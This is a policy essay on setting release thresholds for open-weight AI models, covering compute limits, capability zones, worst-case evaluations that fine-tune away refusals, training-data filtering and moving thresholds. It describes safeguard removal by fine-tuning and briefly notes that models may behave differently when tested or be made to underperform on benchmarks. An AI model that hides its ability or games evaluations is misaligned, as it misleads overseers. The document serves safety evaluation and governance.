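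They argue that the same capability should count as more dangerous in an open model because of how the first three interact. Publication gives the weights to all four groups at once, whereas a hosted service can exclude some people. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove an open model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them and upload the altered copy. Evaluators should therefore judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training. They can judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Suppose an open model and a hosted one can both explain a difficult step in making a toxin, but normally refuse to. If the provider can keep the hosted model refusing, that model may stay below the threshold while the open one crosses it.

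This argument depends on how easily people can remove safeguards, and Tse and colleagues collect fairly strong evidence on this. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works much better, and recent studies found that it didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This gives developers a legitimate way to bring a capable model below the threshold, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

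Openness also helps defenders, who can study an open model, run it on their own systems and build local protections, which raises resilience. Tse and colleagues don't claim to know whether this lowers the overall risk, which depends on whether defences improve faster than open models do and faster than attackers obtain those models.

The judgment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone deliberately removes the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. It might give the weights to vetted researchers, or offer the model through an API while it decides whether to publish. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until evaluators have reassessed the model. If a published model turns out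 to belong in the red zone, the only option left is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

Identity checks and filters can contain yellow-zone risks in a hosted model, but they no longer apply once the model is published, so a yellow rating can't simply permit publication with precautions. Under an international agreement, only green models would clearly qualify for open release. A recipient state that expected to download models might get only supervised access to the yellow ones, perhaps for years.

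Differences in resilience between countries make the scheme's threshold hard to set. Tse and colleagues say that a model can be above or below the threshold depending on "the resilience of the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. A country with well-defended hospitals and banks might withstand the release of a hacking model that would do serious damage in a poorer one. If the council judged each model against the least prepared country, it would publish very little. If it used an average, it would expose some of the states that the open tier is supposed to benefit. One answer is to let each state object to a release because its own defences are weak, but that would give many states a veto.

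Capability thresholds also need evaluators who have access to the weights and know how to draw out a model's full ability. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to test half-heartedly, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Current testing is poor. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026 against four standards of their own for testing open models. One family met all four, and most met none. If the council adopted the three zones now, it would have little of the evidence it needs to place today's models in them.

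### What developers already do

Without an agreed threshold, each company decides for itself which models to release openly, and their rules differ considerably. NTIA observed that several developers of open models had not always released their most advanced models openly.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai then offered wider access through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This sequence matches the one set out for the yellow zone, though the account comes from the framework that Z.ai co-wrote, so the company is reporting favorably on its own conduct.

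Meta had a safety framework by mid-2025, but Özcan and colleagues found no commitment in it to publish results. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models that year, it did not publish an assessment of them against the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had applied its threshold, or how close the models had come to it.

As of the same date, the French company Mistral had published only a method for moderating user inputs, and no further testing of what its models could do. People who run the weights themselves can leave such a filter out. But Mistral had reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice, which is more demanding than its own policy. Under the code, the riskiest general-purpose models, including open ones, should undergo evaluations and adversarial tests.

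In August 2025, the month it released gpt-oss, OpenAI adapted open models for biological and hacking misuse, then compared them with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk a release would add. This experiment comes closer to the measurement a capability threshold requires than Z.ai's procedure, which mainly governs who gets access and when. It also raises the question of what a release should be compared with.

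### Distance from other models

The council could compare a model with those people already have, rather than ask whether it is dangerous in itself. One version would let a developer publish a model once it is, say, twelve months behind the best closed model. Another would compare it with the best open model.

Anyone can measure the gap between two available models by running both on the same tests. But the number of months by which one lags the other depends on the test. In 2026, the lag was months longer in hacking than on one general index. An agreement would have to name the index, the statistical rule for deciding when two models tie, and the date from which to count the lag.

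The agreement would also have to say whether unreleased models count when identifying the strongest model. If they don't, a company could limit what others may release openly by keeping its best model secret. Counting them would mean that a few companies supply the measurement that determines what everyone else may publish. A developer that wants to release a model openly could also let it do badly on the chosen index so that it appears further behind the strongest.

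A more serious problem with distance from the frontier is that it doesn't measure harm. The rule withholds the best models even when they are harmless, and if models become very dangerous very quickly, it may allow the release of one that is twelve months behind but still dangerous. Tse and colleagues use distance more modestly, to decide how much testing a model needs. An open model that beats the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them could get simpler tests.

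The comparison with available models rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If an open model only provides what is cheap and easy to get elsewhere, withholding it deprives everyone of a benefit and stops almost no attackers. An alarming answer from a model is therefore not always grounds for secrecy, since a search engine or an older model might have given the same answer. The test also requires critics of open release to specify what they are comparing a model with. Tse and colleagues accept the test but note that most current evaluations don't compare models systematically with such a baseline.

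Choosing the baseline is difficult. A closed model with the same ability isn't always a fair comparison, because its provider can still ban people who misuse it. An evaluator who treats the closed model as a full substitute will underestimate the risk that publication adds. The best open model is a better comparison, but it changes as new models are released.

If the council allows any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from open models already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, even though every release met the limit. Risk isn't a single number that grows this regularly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about small increases that compound, as Tse and colleagues report. Two developers could also release on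 the same day after comparing their models with the same older one, so neither comparison would count the other new model.

Under the AI Diffusion Framework's floating threshold, one company's decision to publish a very large model would have loosened the export controls on everyone's closed models below it.

Tse and colleagues would have developers periodically review the cumulative trend and ask whether the threshold should change. The council could go further and compare each model with the open models of a fixed date as well as with the latest one. A model that was only slightly more capable than last month's best open model, but much more capable than the best from two years ago, would then need a full capability test. This would slow the rise in open models' capabilities through small steps, but it would sometimes mean withholding a model when an equally capable one is already openly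 available.

### One model under each threshold

A hypothetical model uses 50 billion parameters for each token. Its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, many of them written by a stronger closed model, for a total of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It matches closed models from eight months ago on a general index. It refuses to help with weapons, but after specialists fine-tune it, it can guide a trained biologist through one step of making a virus more dangerous, a step that used to require an expert. An open model from before the agreement can do this almost as well.

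| Threshold | What evaluators find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute below 10²⁶ FLOP | 6% of the limit | Publish |
| Dangerous capability, using the three zones | Serious help with a biological weapon once someone removes the safeguards | Withhold the weights; vetted access at most |
| At least twelve months behind the frontier | Eight months behind | Withhold |
| At least six months behind the frontier | Eight months behind | Publish |
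| Little marginal risk over the best open model | Slightly more help than people can already get | Publish |

The compute threshold would allow the model's release because it counts neither the teacher's training nor later fine-tuning by other people. A lower limit, such as the draft treaty's 10²⁴, would block the model but also many harmless ones. The twelve-month rule withholds it for a reason unrelated to viruses. The rule would also withhold an equally capable model whose developer had removed all the biology from its training data, and both could be released in four months.

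The capability and marginal-risk rules disagree more seriously, because both take account of the biological danger. The case for publishing is that withholding this model would leave the older one in circulation and deprive the health ministry of a better tool. But slightly more help may let one more group succeed, and the next developer will be able to cite this model as its baseline. The strength of these objections depends on how much better the new model is, and evaluators may not be able to measure such a small difference reliably.

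The capability test is the best basis for the final decision because it is the only one of the three that tests directly for the harm the parties want to prevent. The other two measures are more useful earlier. Training compute can help identify models that need testing, provided that a low total doesn't exempt distilled and specialised models, and distance from the frontier can help decide how thorough the tests should be. A marginal-risk argument could count in a developer's favour when the capability result is doubtful, but it shouldn't justify releasing a model that clearly crosses a red line.

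### Who would set it

Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models, and they cite a UN scientific panel that called shared thresholds urgent in July 2026. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues point out that the declaration didn't address problems specific to advanced models, and that the United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign. Under their plan, safety institutes and specialists would define the thresholds. These experts could say what a model can do, but how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits is a political decision that governments would probably keep for themselves.

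Each government would have reasons to prefer a particular measure. A compute limit restricts developers that rely on very large training runs more than those that have learned to do more with fewer chips, so American negotiators might resist a limit that Chinese developers could easily stay under. A threshold tied to the frontier favors whichever country has the strongest unreleased models. A marginal-risk rule is less restrictive for a developer that has already released powerful open models, because those models help set the baseline for judging new releases.

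The US government faces pressure to keep the threshold high. Microsoft argues that American leadership will depend on whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem, not on any one frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed systems and hand leadership in open ones to other countries. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, want more American support for open models to counter the influence that China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. These arguments are mostly about market share and influence, and they give a government reasons to release more than its rival does, regardless of test results.

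China has a similar incentive, because its models already have many users abroad. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that their spread may change which countries the world relies on for technology. A lower threshold would reduce the influence China gains from these models, though Chinese officials have considered restricting the most advanced ones for their own security reasons. Companies with closed models, by contrast, would gain from a low threshold.

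Recipient states would want the strongest models they can get, but those with weak defences would suffer most if the council set the threshold too high. If the United States and China negotiated the threshold between themselves, they could trade influence for market access and leave those states with the risk. Recipient states would therefore need a vote on the threshold itself, as well as a promise of access to the models below it.

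## Testing a model before its weights are released

A capability threshold is useful only if someone can measure the capability before the weights are public. For an open model, it isn't enough to give the finished model dangerous tasks and count how many it completes, because the people governments worry about can modify the model before using it.

### What the test has to estimate

A finished model normally refuses dangerous requests, so testing that version mostly measures its refusals. Evaluators can't tell whether the model could have answered a question it refused until someone removes the refusals through further training. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary question-and-answer testing as a lower limit on the worst a model could do. To estimate the upper limit, evaluators have to modify the model, which requires full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence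 that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

Worst-case evaluation estimates the most that a capable user could do with the weights after release. Evaluators have to decide how much skill and money to assume that user has. If they assume a hobbyist, they will miss what a professional team could do. But an attacker with the resources of a leading developer could train its own model and wouldn't need the release, so the relevant attacker is somewhere between these two.

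### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published example. OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company released it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

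The researchers trained three versions of the model with the software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They trained the first only to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They gave the second a web browser and trained it further on specialist biology, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They trained the third on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

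The main closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High". In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent a user who had got round its safeguards. The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the difference between the released and modified versions was sometimes very large. One test used long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for this.

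The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin. On four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, its average score was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points higher than that of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The extra training made little difference to performance on hacking tasks. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools. No version scored higher than o3. In the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, failed every task unless given hints.

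OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release: whether attackers could raise the model to High in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model didn't reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish, but they didn't intend the study to be the only basis for it.

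The answer to the second question is less certain than the answer to the first. OpenAI modified its own model but not its competitors', so the study doesn't show how dangerous the competitors' models could become if modified. The comparison therefore probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, which is safer than understating it. Wallace and colleagues also warn that their scores are noisy and that most of the tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

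In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against a shifting standard, under its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. SecureBio's tests provided some outside evidence, but OpenAI still decided how much risk was acceptable.

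No developer seems to have published a study like this for a model released in 2026. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still cited OpenAI's study as their example of the method. AISI's more recent hacking tests of Chinese open models were not worst-case evaluations. A new study would be valuable because the hacking results from 2025 are now out of date. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

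### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model fails such a test, its developer can train a new version on data with the dangerous material filtered out. Filtering is harder for an attacker to undo than training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of this approach. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one model on all the text and the others on filtered versions.

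The filter's first stage searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small language model judged the remaining documents and discarded those that seemed dangerous. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed about 8% of all documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase.

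O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on publicly available questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score about 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model assessed each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

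The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were much more resistant to this than models with safeguards added after training. In earlier research, such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This attack was large by the standards of earlier research but much smaller than the one OpenAI had imagined. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour, whereas OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had at least a million dollars. The models were also small. By the usual rule of thumb, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than 1/200 of the total for gpt-oss-120B. The study therefore shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack on a small model, but not how much a well-funded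 attacker could restore in a large one.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to test what happens when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes dangerous text reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

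O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for a model that looks up one fact than for one that can combine fifty papers into a plan. The protection that filtering provides may therefore weaken as models' general ability improves.

Partial filtering may not achieve much. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the text left in gpt-oss's training data was evidently enough to learn from.

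If filtering works on large models, the release threshold could allow a higher level of general ability. The council could publish a filtered model that translates, tutors and writes software better than an unfiltered model it had to withhold because of its knowledge of biology. Some of the missing virology would be useful to a health ministry's scientists. The ministry could give the model the relevant papers when needed, but an attacker could do the same.

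Hacking ability would be harder to remove than dangerous knowledge of biology, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. In OpenAI's study, the model failed at hacking mostly because it struggled with long tasks in general, so a model that gets better at ordinary office work will probably also get better at hacking. Once developers have filtered out the dangerous biology, the risk of hacking may limit how capable an openly released model can be.

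### Gains after release

Published weights don't change, but people find ways to make a model more capable after its release. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, believes much of the danger lies in the software around a model. Such software can let a chatbot run code, open files and carry out a long task on its own. Someone can write better software for an old model years after its release. Training methods also improve, and cheaper chips let users run more computation on each task.

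OpenAI's study suggests that these gains vary widely. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser. Having the model answer many times and choosing its most common answer didn't help. In hacking, repeated attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts at each, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could keep trying after hundreds of failures, but someone breaking into a live network probably couldn't, because the defenders would notice.

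Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly basic tools and small training sets. Even a perfect test couldn't include tools that don't exist yet. The council would therefore need to leave a safety margin by setting the pass mark some way below the level it considers unacceptable.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose evaluators score dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the council considers 60 unacceptable.

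| What the evaluators consider | Change (illustrative) | Score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| The model as released, with refusals | – | 15 |
| Refusals removed | +19 | 34 |
| Specialist training and today's best tools | +14 | 48 |
| Better tools over the next two years | +6 | 54 |
| Better training methods over the same period | +4 | 58 |
| More computation per task | +3 | 61 |
| Allowance for error in the test | +4 | 65 |

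The model would score 15 if tested as released, and would pass easily. It would score 48 in a worst-case evaluation with today's methods, and would still pass. But the expected gains would raise that score by 13 points to 61 within two years, and the test could be wrong by four points. The pass mark should therefore be lowered by 17 points to 43, and the council would withhold the model. The developer could remove more hazardous material from the training data and try again.

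Real gains wouldn't simply add together. Better tools might make further training unnecessary, or tools and training might reinforce each other. The council could estimate the allowance by retesting a two-year-old open model with current tools and seeing how much its score had risen. Progress might speed up afterwards, so this estimate would be only a starting point.

Choosing two years is also a judgment, because the weights will still be available in ten. If the council tried to allow for every future improvement, it would publish almost nothing, so it would have to assume that better defences will eventually make the old model less dangerous. Tse and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be, but they want developers to test again whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes significantly. Repeating a test after publication could give defenders a warning and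 reveal that the council's margin was too small.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

A developer can also gather evidence by opening access gradually, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.3 first to vetted partners, then through an API and finally as open weights. During the API stage, the developer can see how large numbers of people use the model and which requests get past its refusals. But API users can't freely alter the weights, so even a long period without trouble is weak evidence about what a modified copy could do. The vetted partners could have tested this if Z.ai had let them retrain the model. In its account of the release, Z.ai doesn't say whether it did, who the partners were, how long each stage lasted or what result would have stopped the release. Without those details, another government couldn't rely on the outcome. If an agreement used the same sequence, experts from other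 states could join at the partner stage, with the right to modify the model and a pass mark set beforehand.

### Testing for several states at once

National AI institutes are the obvious candidates to do this testing. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, so two governments can share the work, but these two countries are allies and were examining a third country's model. It would be harder for American and Chinese experts to test each other's models before release.

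Secrecy should be less of an obstacle for the open tier than for the strongest models. If a model passes, its weights will soon be public anyway, so the developer loses little by showing them to a rival's experts first. But if it fails, foreign experts will have had access to a model the council considers too dangerous to publish. To reduce that risk, they could work on the developer's machines at its site and leave without a copy. Someone would have to guard or delete the modified versions, which may be more dangerous than the original (OpenAI kept its modified versions private). Institutes may also be reluctant to show a rival their most realistic questions about weapons.

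Most recipient states lack the staff for such tests, but they could pool experts or send observers. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI institutes exchange information with bodies like the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which examines how new technology affects chemical weapons treaties. A similar board could let states without their own AI institute question the test results.

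MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open models are exempt from the American voluntary review partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned in response to talk of restrictions on Chinese open models. A common defence of the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards on closed models too. A better reply is that worst-case evaluation tests the model with its safeguards removed.

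MacCarthy also thinks the exemption weakens the American position in talks with China. If every model had to meet the same safety rules before it could enter the American market, Chinese developers would have a reason to want an agreement on those rules. Exclusion from that market would matter less to a company that gives its models away and earns little from American customers.

The US and China now have a forum where they could discuss testing. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, to continue in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would cover methods, and Bessent didn't promise that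 either country would let the other test its models.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent reported that they had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange on testing had taken place or said what it would cover.

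The prospects for anything larger are poor. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA in October that the realistic short-term goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

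Sharing only evaluation methods could still help set the release threshold. American and Chinese institutes could each run a worst-case evaluation on the same published model, such as gpt-oss-120b, and compare their scores. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, but they would have to agree on the attacker's budget, tools and skills. If their scores still differed widely, it would be too early to set a common threshold.

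## Fixed and moving thresholds as capabilities rise

Even if American and Chinese institutes agreed on how to score a model and the council chose a threshold, the agreement would have to last for years while models improve every few months. Under a fixed threshold, developers could publish models only up to a certain level, so the health ministry's free model would fall further behind the frontier every year. Under a moving threshold, such as twelve months behind the frontier, the ministry would keep getting better models. But so would everyone else, and an ability that the council withheld as dangerous one year would become public the next.

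### Both thresholds on one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which it also used to measure the lag of open models, can quantify this. Each model's score combines results from at least four benchmarks, out of a pool of more than three dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. By September 2026 the best score was 167, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

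In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since then. The table shows a scenario in which this rate continues and the council fixes its threshold at 150.

| Date | Frontier | Fixed threshold | Points behind | Twelve-month threshold | Points behind |
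|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 167 | 150 | 17 | about 150 | 17 |
| September 2027 | 181 (projected) | 150 | 31 | 167 | 14 |
| September 2028 | 195 (projected) | 150 | 45 | 181 (projected) | 14 |

In September 2026, the two rules would have let developers openly release almost the same models, because GPT-5 was then thirteen months old. A year later, the fixed threshold would be 31 points below the frontier, while the moving one would let developers release models as good as Astra.

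*GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Critical is the level above High, and gpt-oss didn't reach even High after OpenAI's researchers had tried to make it dangerous. In September 2027 the twelve-month rule would allow anyone to publish the weights of a model at Astra's level, and if the agreement included a duty to publish, some developers would have to. A model that matches Astra's general score might still be worse at hacking, since open models' lag in 2026 was longer in hacking than on one general index, but the rule wouldn't require anyone to check.

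The fixed threshold would have problems sooner. In May 2026 the best open model was 8 points behind the frontier. If that gap held, by September people could already download models about 9 points better than the agreement's open tier.

### How far to trust the projection

The steady rate is an assumption, and it has changed before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In September 2027, the fixed threshold would be 25 points behind if progress slowed to 8 points a year again, and 45 points behind if it doubled to 28.

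Single scores are also imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range equals about six months of progress. A developer and an inspector could therefore disagree by half a year about when a model should become public, without either cheating.

Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks. An undated dashboard by Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, describes an index of more than fifty benchmarks and puts the frontier at 174. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so part of the rise from 167 may be real, while the rest may come from rescoring. Negotiators could avoid the problem by naming a reference model in the treaty ("no better than GPT-5") and having institutes test it alongside each new model.

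They would also have to choose whether to measure a moving threshold's lag in months or in points. Today a twelve-month lag equals a 14-point lag. If progress became twice as fast, a 14-point lag would last six months, and defenders would have half the time to prepare for a model's release. A lag set in months would preserve the full twelve months, but the ministry's model would then be 28 points behind the frontier.

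### Time to build defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a way to think about how long the delay should be. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees with them about the danger but thinks their plan would fail if governments tried to keep it up for more than a couple of years.

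She distinguishes a policy aimed at the frontier from one aimed at a fixed capability. The best model at any time costs more to train than the last one, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once somebody has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, so more and more people will be able to build a model that has it. To stop everyone from doing so, inspectors would have to watch more people every year and would still succeed less often.

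This counts against a fixed release threshold in particular. If the threshold stayed at 150, inspectors would at first monitor a handful of companies, but might eventually have to monitor university departments too.

Toner would treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can see clearly that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when bad actors can get it. In between, governments and companies build defences, many of them unrelated to AI. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which she supports, and researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon.

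Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that limits on who gets AI become less workable as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. They want societies to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. Neither they nor Toner were designing a treaty, but a moving threshold fits their argument well because defenders would know roughly when the buffer ends. A developer outside the agreement could end it sooner. Whether twelve months is long enough depends on what defenders have to build.

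### Hacking

Defenders could do a good deal to prepare for hacking in a year. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, building the newest models' abilities into common security software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She stresses that she isn't a security expert and that these are only examples.

If selected defenders had supervised access to the withheld model, Astra, during the twelve months, they could use it to search their own code for weaknesses that others could later find with an equally good open model. Toner expects this to work in some cases, though not well enough to rely on alone.

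Installing the fixes would probably take longer than writing them. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but a hospital may have equipment that nobody has updated for years. Toner concedes that overhauling security at infrastructure providers may be extremely difficult. She also warns that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer before any new release.

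So twelve months is a guess, but the council could check it. In the summer of 2027, it could have testers use Astra to attack copies of real hospital and utility networks with their usual defences switched on. If the model still got into most of them, defenders would need more time, even if the twelve months had passed. The test would have to include networks in recipient states, where defences may be weaker.

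### Biology

A year is almost certainly too short to prepare defences against biological threats. Some measures on Toner's list are fairly quick, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Others would take much longer, including a universal flu vaccine, antivirals that work against many viruses, and factories that can switch rapidly to a new treatment. Amodei expects a defence to take several years, and his example in Anthropic's statement is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

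Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they doubt that heavy spending on defence would solve the problem, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, no delay is long enough, and the threshold for biology should stay fixed. Amodei is less certain and would leave the question to testing before release. But such tests can only measure what a model contributes to an attack, not how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine.

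Toner thought that the buffer for biology had already begun in early 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving meaningful help. By September 2027 governments will have had about two and a half years of warning. That should be enough to set up DNA screening, but probably not to finish the vaccines.

### Separate thresholds

The council could therefore set one threshold for biology and another for hacking. Filtering the training data works best in biology, which helps because defence is slowest there.

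A sensible arrangement would keep the biology threshold fixed and let the hacking threshold rise after a delay. General ability would need no separate threshold. The health ministry could then receive better models every year for translation, teaching and record-keeping, as long as developers had filtered out the virology and network defences had kept up with the models' hacking abilities.

Filtering would delay the dilemma, but it may protect less as models' general ability rises. Once a filtered model could work out the missing biology from published papers, it would fail the fixed biology test, and the developer would have nothing more to filter out. From then on, the biology threshold would also limit how generally capable an openly released model could be.

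### The line of 1946

American officials faced a similar problem when they planned the international control of atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published in March 1946, divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international authority would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, generate electricity. The report argued that a complete international monopoly would be too hard to live under and that the plan might lose support as a result. Releasing weaker models openly would similarly make an AI agreement easier to live with and support.

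The power reactors were the doubtful case, because their fuel was a bomb material. The consultants relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element (a form with a different atomic weight). The mixture would still work in a reactor but wouldn't readily explode, and ordinary chemistry couldn't separate it. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They called such a reactor safe because misuse would be slow and conspicuous, which would give other countries something like Toner's buffer.

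Scientists qualified this within weeks. Much of the technical detail was secret, and the public thought denaturing gave more protection than it did. On 9 April the State Department released a statement by twelve people from the wartime bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. They said denaturing couldn't provide adequate safety by itself, and in some cases would only make a weapon less effective. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a country might already have such a plant, it would be unwise to count on even one year.

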